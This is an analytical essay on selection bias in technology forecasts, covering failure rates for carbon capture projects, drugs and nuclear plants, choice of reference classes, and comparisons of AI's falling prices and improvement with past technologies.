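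Some forecasts can't be graded fairly until their deadline passes. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in California over the next 30 years. In 2019 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck an area where the forecast gave less than a 10% chance of one above magnitude 6.7. Counting this against the forecast now would be unfair, because the areas where no such earthquake has struck can't count in its favor until 2038. Lehmann's remedy is to set aside every forecast whose deadline has not passed, even if the event has already happened. A better one is for forecasters to give a probability for each year, which reviewers can check at any time.

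Surveys about AI are open to this bias. When Alexander graded the 2022 survey of AI researchers, nine milestones had come early and none could yet have been late. AI's early success at proving theorems already counts against the researchers' forecast of 2037, but a milestone they expected in 2037 that proves too hard will not be overdue until then. A list of misses made before the forecast dates will always make experts look too conservative.

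But the bias cannot explain everything in that survey. Eight of the nine milestones arrived before the researchers' 90% ranges began. If those ranges were well calibrated, only about 5% of all milestones should arrive that early, which is fewer than two of the 32. This comparison counts every milestone, settled or not, so it avoids the problem that Lehmann describes. It still overstates the evidence, because ChatGPT met five milestones at once.

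### Whether the missing failures undermine the forecasts

The energy researcher Danny Cullenward, in *Improving the Epistemological Basis for Energy Policy Modeling and Analysis*, raises the broadest objection to forecasting from learning curves. Climate policy models require cost estimates for each energy technology decades ahead, and many modelers take them from learning curves. But almost all studies of learning examine widely adopted technologies, and many more technologies fail than succeed. Cullenward concludes that modelers cannot tell in advance how fast a new technology's cost will fall with experience, or whether it will fall at all.

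The datasets support his premise about which technologies researchers study. He gives no figures for his claim that most technologies fail, and the share that fail depends on what counts as a technology and when a project counts as begun. His conclusion also assumes that the failures had lower learning rates than the successes. This is plausible, since a product that stays expensive is more likely to fail. But a product can also fail while its cost is falling quickly, if a rival's cost falls faster or few people want it.

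One reply is that a hindcast only predicts the later cost of a product that people already make and whose cost has been recorded for several years. For solar modules in 2013, which had 34 years of price data, it hardly matters how many other inventions never reached the market. This is a good reply for established technologies.

Farmer and Lafond's test of cost forecasts is weaker over long horizons because it depends more on products that survived. Their method needs six years of cost data to make a forecast, so testing a 20-year forecast takes 26 years of data. A product withdrawn after 15 years can test forecasts only up to nine years ahead, even if its records survive. The right comparison group would be every product that had six years of cost data when the forecast was made, including those whose makers later gave up. In the existing data, costs tended to fall slightly less than forecast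 at horizons beyond 11 years, and a complete record would probably show a larger shortfall.

Farmer and Lafond also tested whether their results depended on the choice of technologies. They drew 26 of the 53 at random, repeated this 10,000 times, and found that forecast errors grew with the horizon in the same way. The pattern was therefore not produced by a handful of unusual technologies. But because every draw came from the same 53, the test cannot show what technologies missing from the dataset would have done.

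Nagy and colleagues offer a related defense, that combining many independent datasets makes the biases in the database random rather than systematic. This is right about errors that differ from one dataset to the next. For an average over n datasets,

expected squared error = (shared bias)² + (variance of the separate errors) ÷ n

Averaging 62 datasets shrinks independent errors, such as a misreported price, about eightfold, but it does not reduce a bias that all the datasets share, however many there are. These datasets share a bias because they all depend on published records of products that lasted.

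Openness about the filters is a better defense. Farmer and Lafond publish the drift, volatility and p-value of all 66 technologies, so readers can add back the 13 that were filtered out. Wagenvoort kept a copy of the data after each cleaning step. These disclosures make it possible to measure the effect of the filters, but not the effect of the original search.

Cullenward's objection is strongest for technologies that have no cost record. The National Academies' *Uses and Abuses of Learning, Experience, and Knowledge Curves*, an account of a workshop session, notes that modelers often borrow a curve from other technologies in such cases. Restricting the question to products already on the market doesn't help, because the new technology isn't one of them. Cullenward's example is carbon capture and storage, which forecasters relied on everywhere before anyone had commercialized it. A modeler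 who gives such a technology the average learning rate of the recorded ones assumes that it will survive long enough to have a cost record too.

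## How far the missing failures change the forecasts

How much this assumption distorts a forecast depends on how often technologies fail and how much more likely successes are than failures to leave a record. Suppose 20% of new technologies succeed, and researchers find records for 90% of the successes but only 10% of the failures. Out of 1,000 technologies, they would find 180 of the 200 successes and 80 of the 800 failures. Successes would make up 180 of the 260 cases found, or 69%.

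The calculation is simplest with odds, the ratio of successes to failures:

recorded odds = true odds × (share of successes recorded ÷ share of failures recorded)

Here the true odds of success are 1 to 4 and a success is nine times as likely as a failure to leave a record, so the recorded odds are 9 to 4. The size of this distortion depends only on the ratio of the two recording rates. If researchers found 45% of the successes and 5% of the failures, their collection would be half as large but would show the same 9 to 4 odds. The table gives the share of successes among recorded cases for other ratios.

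| True success rate | Success and failure equally likely to leave a record | Success 3 times as likely | 9 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 32% | 61% |
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 77% |
| 20% | 20% | 43% | 69% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 97% |

Forecasters usually have to estimate the true success rate from the recorded cases. If 90% of those are successes, the true rate could be 75%, 50% or 23%, depending on whether successes are 3, 9 or 30 times as likely to be recorded as failures. The calculation doesn't work for a collection with no abandoned technologies, such as Farmer and Lafond's.

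To estimate a success rate without this distortion, researchers need a list of attempts that somebody drew up before anyone knew the outcomes.

### Carbon capture projects

Carbon capture comes close to having such a list. Companies announce plants years before they build them, because they need permits and subsidies, so even a failed project usually leaves a record. *Explaining successful and failed investments in U.S. carbon capture and storage* (Abdulla, Hanna and colleagues, 2021) used a US government database of 149 projects worldwide that planned to store carbon dioxide and be running by 2020. Developers had terminated more than 100 of them or put them on indefinite hold, so fewer than a third can have succeeded.

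The rate depended heavily on the type of plant. More than 70% of the proposed gas-processing projects were in operation. These plants separate carbon dioxide from natural gas, and since the 1970s their owners have sold it to oil companies, which pump it underground to push out more oil. Power stations had no such established business, and close to 90% of their proposed capacity was never built.

Abdulla and colleagues then studied the American projects in detail. Only 39 of the 51 had enough public documentation to analyze, and developers had built 20 of those, or 51%. If they built none of the other 12, the American success rate was 39%, and if they built all of them it was 63%. The lower end is more plausible, since a plant that was built is easier to document than one canceled before construction. Even a study designed to avoid selection bias can therefore lose nearly a quarter of its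 cases for lack of records.

Measured by capacity, the failure rate is higher. Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell (2024), in *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage*, collected commercial projects from 1972 onward and calculated

failure rate = capacity of failed projects ÷ capacity of all planned projects

The result was 88%. If a developer builds a plant that captures 1 million tons a year and cancels one that would have captured 4 million, the failure rate is 50% by count but 80% by capacity. Larger projects do fail more often. Wang, Akimoto and Nemet (2021) analyzed 263 carbon capture projects from 1995 to 2018 and found that each additional million tons of yearly capacity raised the risk of failure by nearly 50%.

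Kazlou and colleagues also give failure rates for other energy technologies that depended on government support. Between 1972 and 1982, 45% of nuclear plants planned in the United States failed. The rate was 66% for new kinds of solar plant, mainly those that concentrate sunlight to make heat, and over 90% for floating offshore wind.

Kazlou and colleagues had to combine old yearly reports with databases that are no longer maintained, because a current list would not have been enough to find the failures. The Global CCS Institute's *Global Status of CCS 2026* (2026) counts 113 projects in operation at the end of July, 59 in construction, 308 in advanced development and 352 in early development. None of these categories includes canceled projects, so the counts can't be used to calculate a success rate. *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (2024) avoids the same problem for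 hydrogen plants by comparing successive editions of the International Energy Agency (IEA) database. Each plant in the database has a permanent number, so the comparison shows which plants opened, were delayed or disappeared.

The carbon capture failure rates have already been partly tested as forecasts. Kazlou and colleagues applied them to the projects announced by 2022, which would have brought world capacity to 340 million tons a year by 2030 if all had succeeded.

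| Assumed failure rate | Source of the rate | Capacity in 2030, million tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The developers' own plans | 340 |
| 45% | American nuclear plants | 200 |
| 76% | Past carbon capture, adjusted for today's mix of projects | 110 |
| 88% | Past carbon capture | 70 |

The Global CCS Institute puts operating capacity in July 2026 at 68 million tons, with another 56 million under construction. If those plants open, capacity will be close to the 76% forecast. This comparison is loose because the two groups count projects differently and some of the plants may date from after 2022. Projects take about five years on average, though, so few that start now will be running by 2030. The IEA's *Policy and financing momentum sustain CCUS progress despite setbacks* (2026) reports that developers have pushed much of the planned capacity back toward 2035. So far, the reference class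 of past projects has predicted capacity much better than the plans have.

"Success" also needs a definition. The GAO, the US government's audit office, reviewed $1.1 billion of federal spending on carbon capture demonstration projects and found that coal projects generally did worse than industrial ones. Only one of eight coal projects entered operation, and the plant's owner shut the capture equipment down in 2020, when low oil prices made the carbon dioxide less valuable. The equipment restarted in 2023, so a reviewer would have counted the plant as a success in 2019, a failure in 2021 and a success today.

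### Drugs from first human trial to approval

Drug development has a much larger record. A new drug goes through a small safety trial in people (Phase I), a trial of whether it works (Phase II), a large comparison with existing treatment or a placebo (Phase III), and then review by a regulator. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) estimates that 6.7% of the drugs that enter Phase I reach approval, based on almost 11,000 drug-disease combinations between 2014 and 2023. The estimate was 7.9% three years earlier, and pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling* gives 10.4% for 2014. IQVIA (2026), a health data company, reports that success rates held steady in 2025.

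Most such estimates multiply the success rates of the separate stages. For the 7.9% figure, which covers 2011 to 2020, the calculation was

52.0% × 28.9% × 57.8% × 90.6% = 7.9%

CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020* covers 12,728 moves out of a stage by 9,704 drug programs. The success rates for the four stages come partly from different drugs. Because a program counts only when it leaves a stage, the method will overstate the success rate if companies are slower to declare a failure than to announce a success.

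Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, consider the stage-by-stage method biased. They compared the number of drugs that 18 large companies brought into Phase I between 2006 and 2022 with the number the US regulator approved. The companies' success rates averaged 14.3% and ranged from 8% to 23%.

Much of the gap between 14.3% and 6.7% probably arises because the two studies count different things. If a company tests one drug against four diseases and wins approval for one of them, Citeline's method counts one success in four attempts, while Schuhmacher and colleagues count one success in one. Large companies may also choose or test drugs better than the industry as a whole. Both figures are valid, but a forecaster needs to know whether the question is about a drug or about a drug for a particular disease.

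The starting point changes the rate even more. The same four percentages give a drug that has reached Phase III a 52% chance of approval, because it has already survived the stages where most drugs fail. Counting from the laboratory would lower the rate well below 7.9%, since most candidates never reach a human trial. Even the Phase I count may miss some failures, because US law requires companies to register most later trials but exempts Phase I.

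### A list of predictions from 1967

Projects and drugs enter these records once somebody has started to spend money on them, but a list of predictions can include ideas that looked promising before then. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Because the list was in print, nobody could later drop the failures.

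Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) grades these predictions. According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), eight people with scientific and technical backgrounds independently scored each prediction from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (an absurd one). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant one that had not come true yet. Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed.

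The pass mark was strict. If seven judges gave a prediction a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the prediction failed. Many predictions were also vague, and the judges disagreed most about those. The 45% could therefore have been somewhat higher under another rule.

The best-rated predictions included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation for months at a time and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright found that about 80% of the predictions about computers and communications had come true, while no other field reached 50%. A historian who started from the technologies in use in 2000 and traced their origins would have found nearly all the successes on Kahn and Wiener's list, but little about hibernation.

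Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for "a great likelihood" of each innovation and that they would probably agree in 90% to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser argues that they thought the innovations more than fairly likely, because they followed the list with 25 "less likely" ones, at even odds "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one are a probability of 83%, so they must have put the main 100 above that. He adds that nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same innovations, so we can't tell whether Kahn and Wiener did worse than their contemporaries would have.

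The list measures how often informed people's favorite ideas arrived on time, not how often attempts succeed. Few people seriously tried to make humans hibernate, for example, and some innovations that missed the deadline may still arrive.

### Improvement rates estimated from patents

These records show whether a technology arrived, but not how fast it improved. For technologies nobody has tracked, patents can help estimate how fast they improved. Inventors patent many ideas that never sell, so patents cover failures better than price series do.

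Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, sorted 97% of American patents into 1,757 domains, each made up of inventions that do the same job using the same scientific principles. They then calculated how central each domain's patents are in the network of citations between patents, meaning how much later inventions build on them. Among about 30 fields with measured performance, those with more central patents had improved faster. The researchers used that relationship to estimate a yearly improvement rate for every domain.

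The estimated improvement rates range from 1.9% a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 228.8%, for software that manages computer networks. Most of the fastest domains are software. More than 80% of the domains improve by less than 25% a year. The log cost of the median technology in Farmer and Lafond's sample fell by 0.07 a year, so buyers got about 7% more for their money each year, which is within the range of most domains. Transistors gave buyers about 65% more each year, which is faster than the great majority of domains.

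The patent estimates therefore give no sign that the cost datasets greatly overstate the typical pace of improvement, but this is weak evidence. Singh and colleagues estimated performance, which can rise faster or slower than cost falls. They also derived the link between patents and improvement from the 30 or so fields that somebody had chosen to measure, so their estimates may carry over the selection bias they seem to avoid. And because their method predicts the logarithm of the improvement rate, it gives every domain a positive rate and cannot identify a technology that has stalled or one whose cost has risen, as nuclear power's did.

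### What dead mutual funds did to average returns

Researchers have measured survivorship bias directly in finance. Managers often close mutual funds that perform badly or merge them into better ones, so databases that list only current funds leave out many of the worst results. American funds have to publish their returns while they exist, so researchers could add the closed and merged funds back to the data.

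Ranse (2025), in *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices*, reports that the best-known studies found that leaving out defunct funds inflates average returns by about 1 to 2 percentage points a year. In one of them, the economist Burton Malkiel found that American stock funds that survived to 1991 had returned about 17.1% a year over the previous decade, compared with 15.7% for all funds. Over that decade, a dollar would have grown to $4.85 at the survivors' rate and $4.30 at the rate for all funds.

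The bias grows with the length of the record. In 2002 Mark Carhart and three colleagues found that it was 0.07 percentage points a year in one-year samples but about 1 percentage point a year in samples longer than 15 years. Few funds close within a year, and managers tend to close a fund after several bad years.

Ranse's own study found a larger bias among small Indian companies. He compared the 252 companies in a stock index in September 2025 with all 1,437 that he estimated had belonged to it since 2016. The current members had returned 26.17% a year and the full set 21.23%. Only 16.1% of the 1,437 had left the stock exchange. About a third had become too small for the index, and another third too big. The index therefore lost successes as well as failures, as the technology datasets did when researchers dropped batteries and DNA sequencing.

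Part of Ranse's gap comes from a different error. An investor in 2016 could not have known which companies would be in the index in 2025, and some of them joined only because their shares had risen. Ranse also had no official list of past members, so he reconstructed one by ranking companies by the value of shares traded.

No study appears to have measured the equivalent bias in the technology cost datasets. The figures for funds aren't a substitute, because a year's return on shares and a year's fall in cost are different quantities, and funds may close for different reasons than products do. In one of the mutual fund studies, published in 1996, Edwin Elton and two colleagues followed every American stock fund that existed at the end of 1976, including those that later merged. A technology researcher could do the same with every product in an old industrial catalog, although the prices of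 withdrawn products would be much harder to find than the returns of defunct funds.

### Whether a new technology will reach use

Selection bias is large in forecasts of whether a new technology will come into use at all. The table starts with the success rates from the lists of attempts and predictions, and shows the rates a forecaster would see if successes were nine times as likely as failures to leave a record. The factor of nine is illustrative, since nobody has measured it.

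| Attempts | Period | Actual success rate | Successes among recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug and disease combinations entering Phase I | 2014–2023 | 6.7% | 39% |
| Planned carbon capture capacity | 1972–2017 | 12% | 55% |
| Drugs entering Phase I at 18 large companies | 2006–2022 | 14.3% | 60% |
| Kahn and Wiener's predictions | 1967–2000 | 45% | 88% |
| Planned American nuclear plants | 1972–1982 | 55% | 92% |

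A forecaster who used the recorded cases would conclude that all but one of these types of venture succeeded more often than they failed, but only nuclear plants did. The recorded rate overstates success most where success is rare. It is nearly six times the true rate for the drugs in the first row, and 1.7 times for nuclear plants.

The success rates range from 7% to 55%, so no single rate can replace the biased one. The closest reference class will usually match on stage of development and on who pays. Abdulla and colleagues found that the best predictors of a carbon capture project's success included credible revenue, government support, capital cost and the maturity of the equipment. The experts they asked separately reached similar conclusions.

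These rates also describe single attempts, and a technology can survive many failed attempts. If each of ten projects had a 12% chance of success and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or 72%. The real chance is lower because one change in oil prices or subsidies can stop many projects at once. Carbon capture is in use at more than 100 sites despite its record of cancellations. A forecaster who applied the 88% failure rate to the whole technology would have been too pessimistic, and one who studied only the working plants would have been too optimistic.

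### How fast an established technology will improve

The bias is smaller in forecasts of how fast an established product will improve over the next few years, because these start from the product's own cost record. The main remaining risk is that products whose costs stopped falling dropped out of the test data.

A harsh assumption gives a sense of how much the missing failures could change the forecasts. Suppose a product's log cost has fallen by 0.07 a year for ten years, and that a quarter of such products disappear from the data within five years and half within twenty. Suppose also that the cost of every product that disappears stopped falling on the day of the forecast, while the other costs kept to their trends.

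| Years ahead | Forecast fall in log cost | Share of products missing | Average amount by which costs exceed the forecast | Ordinary forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 25% | 9% | about 30% |
| 20 | 1.40 | 50% | a factor of 2.0 | a factor of 2.1 |

The last column comes from Farmer and Lafond's error formula, with their autocorrelation of 0.63 and the volatility they found typical of products improving at this speed. Over five years, even this much selection bias adds an error less than a third as large as the ordinary forecast error. Over twenty years the two errors are about equal, so a forecaster who ignored the missing products would be far too confident as well as too optimistic. In the mutual fund data, the bias is likewise negligible over one year and substantial over fifteen.

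The real bias at short horizons is probably smaller than this. Most established products last longer than the example assumes, and a maker can withdraw one while its cost is still falling. Farmer and Lafond's exclusion of 13 technologies changes the median product's expected cost in five years by only about 5%.

A technology with no sales yet needs two forecasts: whether it will reach production, and how fast its cost will fall if it does. Suppose it has a 20% chance of reaching production, and products like it typically halve in cost over their first ten years. A modeler who uses only the second figure to predict that the cost will halve has at least an 80% chance of being wrong, even if that figure is exactly right.

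## Which past technologies AI should be compared with

Forecasters who want to learn about AI from past technologies have to decide which ones it resembles. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty with John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis considering a stay in Madeira. Suppose living there harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Smith belongs to both groups, so a prediction based on one would contradict a prediction based on the other.

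Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that it affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions, including theories that treat probability as a degree of belief. He answers that probabilities are always conditional. Smith has one chance of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, but no unconditional chance. Hájek concedes that this leaves a practical problem, because Smith still has to decide which probability to act on.

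Smith's doctor would look for records of English patients with tuberculosis, since a narrower class uses more of what she knows about him. But each added detail leaves fewer cases to count. AI is an information technology, a product with a price, a research goal since 1956, and a field in which spending has grown extremely fast. A class limited to technologies with all four features would contain no past cases.

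### Technologies with cost records

The broadest class with good numbers is the 66 technologies whose costs Farmer and Lafond compiled. The median technology's log cost fell by 0.06 a year, so a forecaster who treats AI as a typical member would expect its price to fall by about a quarter in five years. A forecaster who narrows the class to information technology would expect a much faster fall. Transistor costs, for example, fell by 0.50 a year in log terms, which would cut a price to about a twelfth in five years.

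Neither class fits AI closely. The 66 technologies include chemicals, energy, food and hardware, but no software. An AI developer can improve its product by changing how it trains a model, without building a factory, so the pace at which ethylene got cheaper may be a poor guide to progress in AI. But AI also needs chips and electricity, which come from factories and power plants.

### Ambitious research goals

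A forecaster can also treat AI as a research goal and ask how long such goals take to reach. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked this about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He used only the length of the effort, which he dates from 1956, and the difficulty of comparable goals, deliberately leaving out any judgment of how close AI had come to AGI.

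He began with Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating the chance of an event from its record. After n years without success, the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) for the next year. By the end of 2020 researchers had been trying for 64 years, so the chance for 2021 was 1 in 66, and the chance of success by the end of 2036 was 20%. But the rule also implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year, which Davidson considers far too high. He replaced it with a first-year chance of 1/N, where a larger N means a harder goal:

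chance of success next year = 1 / (N + n)

The chance of success within five years is then 5/(N + n + 4). Davidson took his values for the first-year chance from four reference classes. The table applies his formula to 2027 through 2031, assuming nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI, 2027–2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field tried to build, conservative estimate | 1/300 | 1.3% |
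| The same class, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 4.0% |
| Technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 2.9% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 2.5% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 2.0% |
| Laplace's rule, for comparison | 1/2 | 6.6% |

Davidson considers the class of ambitious technologies the most relevant. He lists 11 such efforts, all successful, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list omits failures, his conservative estimate gives such an effort only a 25% chance of success within a century. He uses the technologies that people were pursuing in 2020 to check the method. He counted ten transformative ones and did not want a formula that predicted a rush of breakthroughs in the next decade. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but he doubts that solving one is much like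 building AGI.

Davidson's best guess, a first-year chance of 1/300, gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. When he measured effort in researcher-years or computing power instead of calendar years, the chance rose to 8% and 15% respectively, because both were growing quickly, so each year counted as more attempts. He gave each of the three versions a starting weight of 30%, and the possibility that AGI is impossible 10%. The combined chance was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

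The same method can combine reference classes. A forecaster gives each class a starting weight, multiplies it by the probability that the class assigned to what has happened since, and rescales the weights to add up to one. If the first-year chance of success is 1/N, the probability of 70 years without success is (N − 1)/(N + 69). This is 1% under Laplace's rule, 41% with a first-year chance of 1/50, and 81% with 1/300. If the three classes start with equal weights, their new weights are about 1%, 33% and 66%, and the combined chance of AGI by the end of 2031 is 2.3%.

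A reader commenting on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a post explaining the model, objects that AGI research has no clear "first trial" and that the model is useless without one. Davidson argues that the trials need not be literal. He sees them as a way to spread probability over future effort, and thinks the answer depends mainly on the estimate of difficulty.

Davidson's estimates leave out visible progress, which is a more serious limitation. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term probabilities of AGI too high, because AI systems were still far from AGI. But the longest task that METR finds AI can complete half the time grew from a few seconds in 2019 to about 12 hours in early 2026. If such progress is ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2031 as in one where it doesn't, a 2.3% chance of AGI by 2031 rises to 19%. The factor of ten is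 illustrative, but even a moderate adjustment for recent progress changes the forecast more than the choice among Davidson's classes does.

### Technologies that levelled off

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios for 2030 that the OECD developed, each with a historical analogue.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical analogue |
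|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, with a lot of human support | Airliner speed, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants on longer tasks | Antibiotics, with many discoveries from the 1940s to the 1960s and fewer afterward |
| Progress continues | Complete many digital tasks that take people a month | Moore's law |
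| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues consider all four outcomes plausible and give no probabilities. To estimate how often each outcome happens, a forecaster needs more than one analogue per outcome. A collection of many trends would help, such as the one from AI Impacts, in which roughly 4% of trends stalled each year.

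Moore's law is a precedent for how long a trend can last, but not for how fast AI improves. Bengio and colleagues estimate that in 2025 AI could complete tasks 2.5 hours long half the time. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take six more doublings. At the pace of Moore's law, one doubling every two years, that would take until about 2037, seven years after the scenario's date of 2030. At one doubling every seven months, it would take three and a half years.

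The aircraft analogy depends on AI having an obstacle like the ones that stopped airliners. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and faster flight burned more fuel than most passengers would pay for. Bengio and colleagues suggest several possible obstacles for AI:

- **Text.** The public internet holds about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of high-quality text, and developers already train models on nearly that much. They could add images, video and text that AI systems write, although training on unchecked AI output can make models worse.
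- **Electricity.** The largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. American construction plans are probably enough for about 10.
- **Chips.** A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, but production could still support the present growth in training until 2030 if investment continues.

None of these looks like a sound barrier. Engineers in the 1950s could measure how drag rises with speed, but nobody has an equivalent measurement of how far present AI methods can go. The stall scenario assumes that gains hit their limits after 2025, but AI systems improved a great deal during 2026, so any stall will have to start later. Airliner speeds stalled while flying became much cheaper per seat, and AI could likewise level off in ability while its price keeps falling.

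### How fast AI has become cheaper

In September 2026 Roodman and Bye compared AI's price with the price histories of four earlier technologies. For different dates over three years, they looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on one of these, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science called GPQA Diamond, for 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question, about 725 times less.

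Across the benchmarks, the price of a given score fell by 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell by 39% to 43% per quarter on the games and by 50% to 52% in mathematics. The fall was not always smooth. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that prices on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

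The price decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years after a system first reaches a given score. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

They conclude that AI has become cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity. These multiples appear to compare yearly changes in the natural logarithm of price. TechSpot reports that battery prices fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, a log change of 0.14 a year. AI's 13-fold yearly decline is a log change of 2.56, which is 18 times as large. The table converts the other multiples in the same way and includes two other estimates of AI's price.

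| Price series | Period | Yearly fall in log price | Times cheaper each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, Roodman and Bye | 2023–2026 | 2.56 | 13 |
| AI, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 2024–2026 | 1.24 | 3.4 |
| AI, Zhu | 2025–2026 | 0.73 | 2.1 |
| DNA sequencing | More than 20 years | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Computing | About 60 years to 2001 | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 0.14 | 1.15 |
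| Electricity | The century to 1973 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

AI's record covers three years, with rougher evidence back to 2021, while the records for the other technologies cover decades. A short record may happen to cover a technology's fastest phase. In describing the full study, Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought* states that AI's price has fallen faster than the prices of the four technologies "ever fell". That is true of their long-run averages but not of every year. According to US government figures, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell 21-fold, from about $7.1 million in October 2007 to $340,000 a year later.

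The result also depends on what counts as the price of AI. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and estimated each model's ability from benchmark scores. Prices fell by only 0.10 a year in log terms when Zhu followed the same product over time, as statistical agencies usually do, but by 0.73 when Zhu adjusted for the better quality of newer models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that prices at a fixed level of ability fell by 71% a year, but the average price buyers paid per token fell by only 17%.

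Roodman and Bye found a much faster fall in prices because they tracked only the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while the two other studies estimated a price level for the whole market. Many customers don't switch to the cheapest model, and those who do may use more of it. Zhu found that the cost of completing a task stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens as tokens got cheaper.

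Zhu estimates that AI is getting cheaper about as fast as DNA sequencing did, which is faster than almost every other technology on record. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends*, an earlier study, estimated that prices were falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. A forecaster predicting when AI will be cheap enough for a particular job should use the price of using AI for that job.

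### What a comparison with transformative technologies can show

Roodman and Bye compared AI only with technologies that had transformed the economy. This makes it harder for AI to stand out, because the group includes some of the fastest-improving technologies on record. DNA sequencing improved the fastest of Farmer and Lafond's 66 technologies. Adding obscure products or failures would probably not turn up anything whose price fell faster for years, although few price records exist for failures.

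The comparison can't show that AI will be transformative, because all four comparators were transformative. It shows how fast transformative technologies became cheaper, but a forecaster needs to know how many fast-improving technologies became transformative. Answering that requires including technologies that improved quickly but had little effect. Electricity transformed industry while getting about 5% cheaper a year, which suggests that speed of improvement was not what made these technologies important.

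The comparison also can't show how long AI's prices will keep falling. Each of the four had a price record lasting decades, and a technology that stopped improving after four years would be unlikely to make the list. To estimate how long the decline will last, a forecaster should include every technology that was improving quickly at AI's present age, whatever happened to it afterward.

### "Exponential trends usually persist, so AI's will"

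People who expect AI to keep improving often rely on an argument of this form:

1. AI has improved exponentially.
2. Most technologies that have improved exponentially keep doing so for years.
3. AI is like those technologies in the ways that matter.
4. So AI will probably keep improving exponentially for years.

The main difficulty with the first premise is that AI tests keep changing. Nagy and colleagues included a technology in their database only if it had at least ten years of data in the same unit, and AI would not qualify. Researchers retire a benchmark once systems score close to 100% on it, and METR replaced or added tasks twice in 2026, so the long-run curve joins measurements from different tests.

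Changing the set of tests can also alter the measured speed. Zhu removed benchmarks whose answers may have been in the models' training data. The ranking of models hardly changed, but the yearly fall in the price index changed by 0.49, two thirds of the fall itself. A growth rate can change this much under a stable ranking because it depends on the size of the gaps between models.

These problems make the speed of improvement uncertain, but AI is clearly improving, since the capability and quality-adjusted price measures all show rapid gains. The short record still makes forecasts less accurate. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, the normalized squared error of a five-year forecast is 13.3 with three years of data and 5.8 with 33 years.

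The second premise is well supported for periods of about five years. Hindcasts of technology costs showed no general bias up to 11 years ahead, and a trend with a 4% chance of stopping each year has an 82% chance of lasting five years. Both figures come mostly from technologies that lasted long enough to be measured.

The third premise is the weakest, because AI's progress has depended on spending that can't keep growing at its present rate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion. Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. Five more years of fourfold growth would bring Anthropic's annual spending to about $40 trillion, roughly a third of the world's current annual output. By comparison, cumulative production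 of transistors grew by about 80% a year.

AI progress could continue even if spending grew more slowly. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year, with a range of two- to sixfold. If computing power also grows fourfold a year, the combined effect is equivalent to 12-fold growth in computing power. Suppose that AI's abilities improve in proportion to the logarithm of this effective computing power, and that the longest task AI can complete now doubles every four months.

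| Growth in computing power | Equivalent growth with better algorithms | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 12-fold | 4 months |
| Doubling each year | 6-fold | 5.5 months |
| None | 3-fold | 9 months |

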